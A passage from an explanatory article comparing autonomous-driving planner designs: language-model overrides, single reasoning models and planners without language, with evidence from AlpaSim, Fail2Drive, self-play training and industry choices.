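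A supporter of overrides could also cite DiMA-Dual, a version of DiMA that keeps the language model running and combines its features with the planner's. It performed better than DiMA alone, so training had not transferred everything useful. DRIFT, the system whose small network imitates a language model's features, likewise scored slightly higher when it also called the real model. Both gaps were measured on ordinary benchmarks and could be larger in rare cases, because a small planner can hold only part of the language model's knowledge, and training does little to preserve knowledge that the training scenes never require.

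### KE:SAI: a small planner without language

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the autonomous driving research group KE:SAI, makes the strongest case for leaving language out. It reports that its planner, which has 68 million parameters, does better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. NVIDIA gives Alpamayo 1's size as 10 billion parameters, almost 150 times as many.

The KE:SAI planner receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three points on the route ahead. It trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours of private data for Alpamayo 1. Training took less than a day on one computer with eight graphics processors.

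The training method targets the shortcut that DriveMind exposed, in which a model continues its current motion and largely ignores the road:

1. The network first learns to recognise the road and other objects, without access to the car's speed.
2. A path generator then learns to drive with the speed but without the route points.
3. Finally, the planner learns to use the route points, but training hides each one 91% of the time. All three are missing in 75% of the examples, so the planner still has to rely on the images.

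AlpaSim is a closed-loop simulator, so it is a much more relevant test than displacement error. It penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress, according to KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026). KE:SAI, NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab use it for a public challenge with a memory limit of 16 GiB and a target of ten new plans per second. At two bytes per parameter, Alpamayo 1's weights alone would take 18.6 GiB, while the KE:SAI planner's would take about 0.13 GiB.

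Alpamayo also has room to improve in AlpaSim. *alpamayo distillation* reports that Alpamayo 1.5 passed 24 of 32 scenes in a separate test and caused a collision in three. That test is too small to give a precise failure rate, and its scenes may differ from those in KE:SAI's comparison.

KE:SAI's result is imperfect evidence against language. The planner's training data included about 7 hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have adapted it to the simulator's reconstructed images. The two systems also differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language. The result does show that a planner can drive well in closed loop without a language model, and that a reasoning model's size and data do not guarantee better driving.

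### Does AlpaSim test the rare cases?

An override is meant for long-tail cases, so a better result in ordinary driving does not show that another design would handle those cases better. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) says that the larger of its two tracks tests whether planners hold up as scenes become more varied and include more long-tail cases. That track includes scenes from nine countries. The challenge measures how long a car can travel without causing an incident, and it does not report separate scores for hazards such as burning vehicles or police hand signals. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes a different challenge for reasoning about long-tail scenes in words.

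Even if the organisers deliberately included more unusual scenes, an average score would mostly reflect the ordinary ones.

Fail2Drive provides better evidence. It has 100 paired routes in CARLA, with 30 objects and 70 scenarios that the tested models had not encountered in training. According to KE:SAI's *Talks*, performance dropped sharply on the unfamiliar routes both for SimLingo, a single model that uses language, and for TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, planners that do not. The models had memorised how to avoid familiar obstacles and ignored new ones.

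AutoAgent0 made its large gain on these same unfamiliar routes, with the simulator paused during each call. Some of that gain may have come from the rule-based checker that triggered the calls.

### Can practice replace general knowledge?

Supporters of planners without language can reply that the planners need more practice with rare situations rather than a language model. In self-play, many copies of a planner drive among each other in a simulator and learn from the results. The copies encounter near-collisions and awkward merges far more often than any recorded fleet does. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that planners trained this way, entirely on synthetic data, come close to the best results on planning benchmarks they have never trained on.

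*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) first trains a teacher with exact knowledge of the scene to drive by trial and error in simulations built from real recordings. The teacher averaged 93.57 across three nuPlan test sets, higher than the recorded human drivers. A camera-only planner then learns from the teacher's paths and achieves leading results on NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark HUGSIM. The teacher can also show several ways through the same scene, such as stopping behind an obstacle or passing it, while a recording contains only the path one driver took.

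Practice should help most with geometry and timing, which cause many of the failures in current benchmarks. A planner that has steered around thousands of blocked lanes may need no advice at the fallen tree. But a planner can practise only what the simulator contains. If no simulated police officer waves traffic through a red light, the planner won't learn that gesture through self-play.

The designs are also less distinct than their names suggest, because a planner that produces no words can still benefit from language in its training. DriveZero's image network, for example, learned partly from SigLIP2, a model trained on pictures paired with text.

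### What companies have chosen

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker that helped develop DriveVLM, paired an end-to-end planner with a slower vision-language model in 2024 and later moved to a single vision-language-action model. XPeng also runs a single model. At Waymo, fast software drives the car and a separate vision-language model provides hints.

NVIDIA develops reasoning models but does not give them sole control. At an industry summit in September 2026, its product director Matt Cragun described a car in which a conventional system and a reasoning system each propose a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. His description appears in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a Japanese report on the event. NVIDIA derives the car's reasoning model from a 34-billion-parameter version. This arrangement resembles an override that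 can replace the planner's path. It keeps a second source of paths, but its safety depends on whether the arbitration layer can select the better one.

These choices show what each company considers practical, given cost and the chips it already has. They are weak evidence about safety, because none of the companies has published a comparison of both designs in the same cars.

The choice is also publicly disputed in China, where new cars with both kinds of system are selling well. *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), an article in the Chinese motor-industry newspaper 中国汽车报, sets out the arguments. Supporters of end-to-end planners without language say that going directly from sensors to controls is simpler, faster and closer to human intuition. Critics reply that such planners need huge amounts of data, cannot explain their decisions and struggle with meaning. Supporters of vision-language-action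 models say that these models understand complex scenes better, take spoken commands and give explanations that help engineers find faults. Their critics say that adding a language module does not create a system designed for driving.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they sound. The KE:SAI planner used far less driving data than Alpamayo 1, so a planner without language does not necessarily need more data. The claim about explanations is also doubtful, because the reasons current models write are a poor guide to the paths they plan. Spoken commands are a real advantage, but a car could process them separately and give the planner a new route. The argument about understanding unfamiliar scenes matters most for safety, but Fail2Drive supports neither side of it.

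### Comparing the designs

| Design | Delay | Independence of errors | Ease of checking | Evidence on rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The planner keeps driving, but advice can arrive seconds later | Partial, if the language model receives its own images | Good for instructions, poor for internal features | Large gain on Fail2Drive with the simulator paused |
| One reasoning model | From under 0.2 s to more than 10 s, with no new path meanwhile | Little, because one network does everything | Readable text that may not explain the path | Large drop on Fail2Drive for SimLingo |
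| Language in training only | No more than the planner's own | None from language while driving | As hard as for any learned planner | Lower open-loop error on an unfamiliar manoeuvre |
| No language | No more than the planner's own | None without a separate checker | As hard as for any learned planner | Large drop on Fail2Drive for two planners |

An override's main advantage is that the language model's errors may be independent of the planner's. That advantage disappears if the language model receives only the planner's object list. The override would still add the delay of running a second model, so DiMA's approach would probably be a better use of the same language model.

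A planner could also combine these designs by learning from a language model, practising in simulation and still calling a separate model in the car. Better training would leave fewer cases for the override to fix, so false alarms would offset a larger share of its benefit. An override that helps 2024 planners may therefore make later ones drive worse.

None of these studies compares all four designs on the same rare scenes with computing time included. Fail2Drive could provide such a comparison if traffic kept moving while each system computed. Every design would need the same base planner and driving data to separate the value of language from that of extra training.
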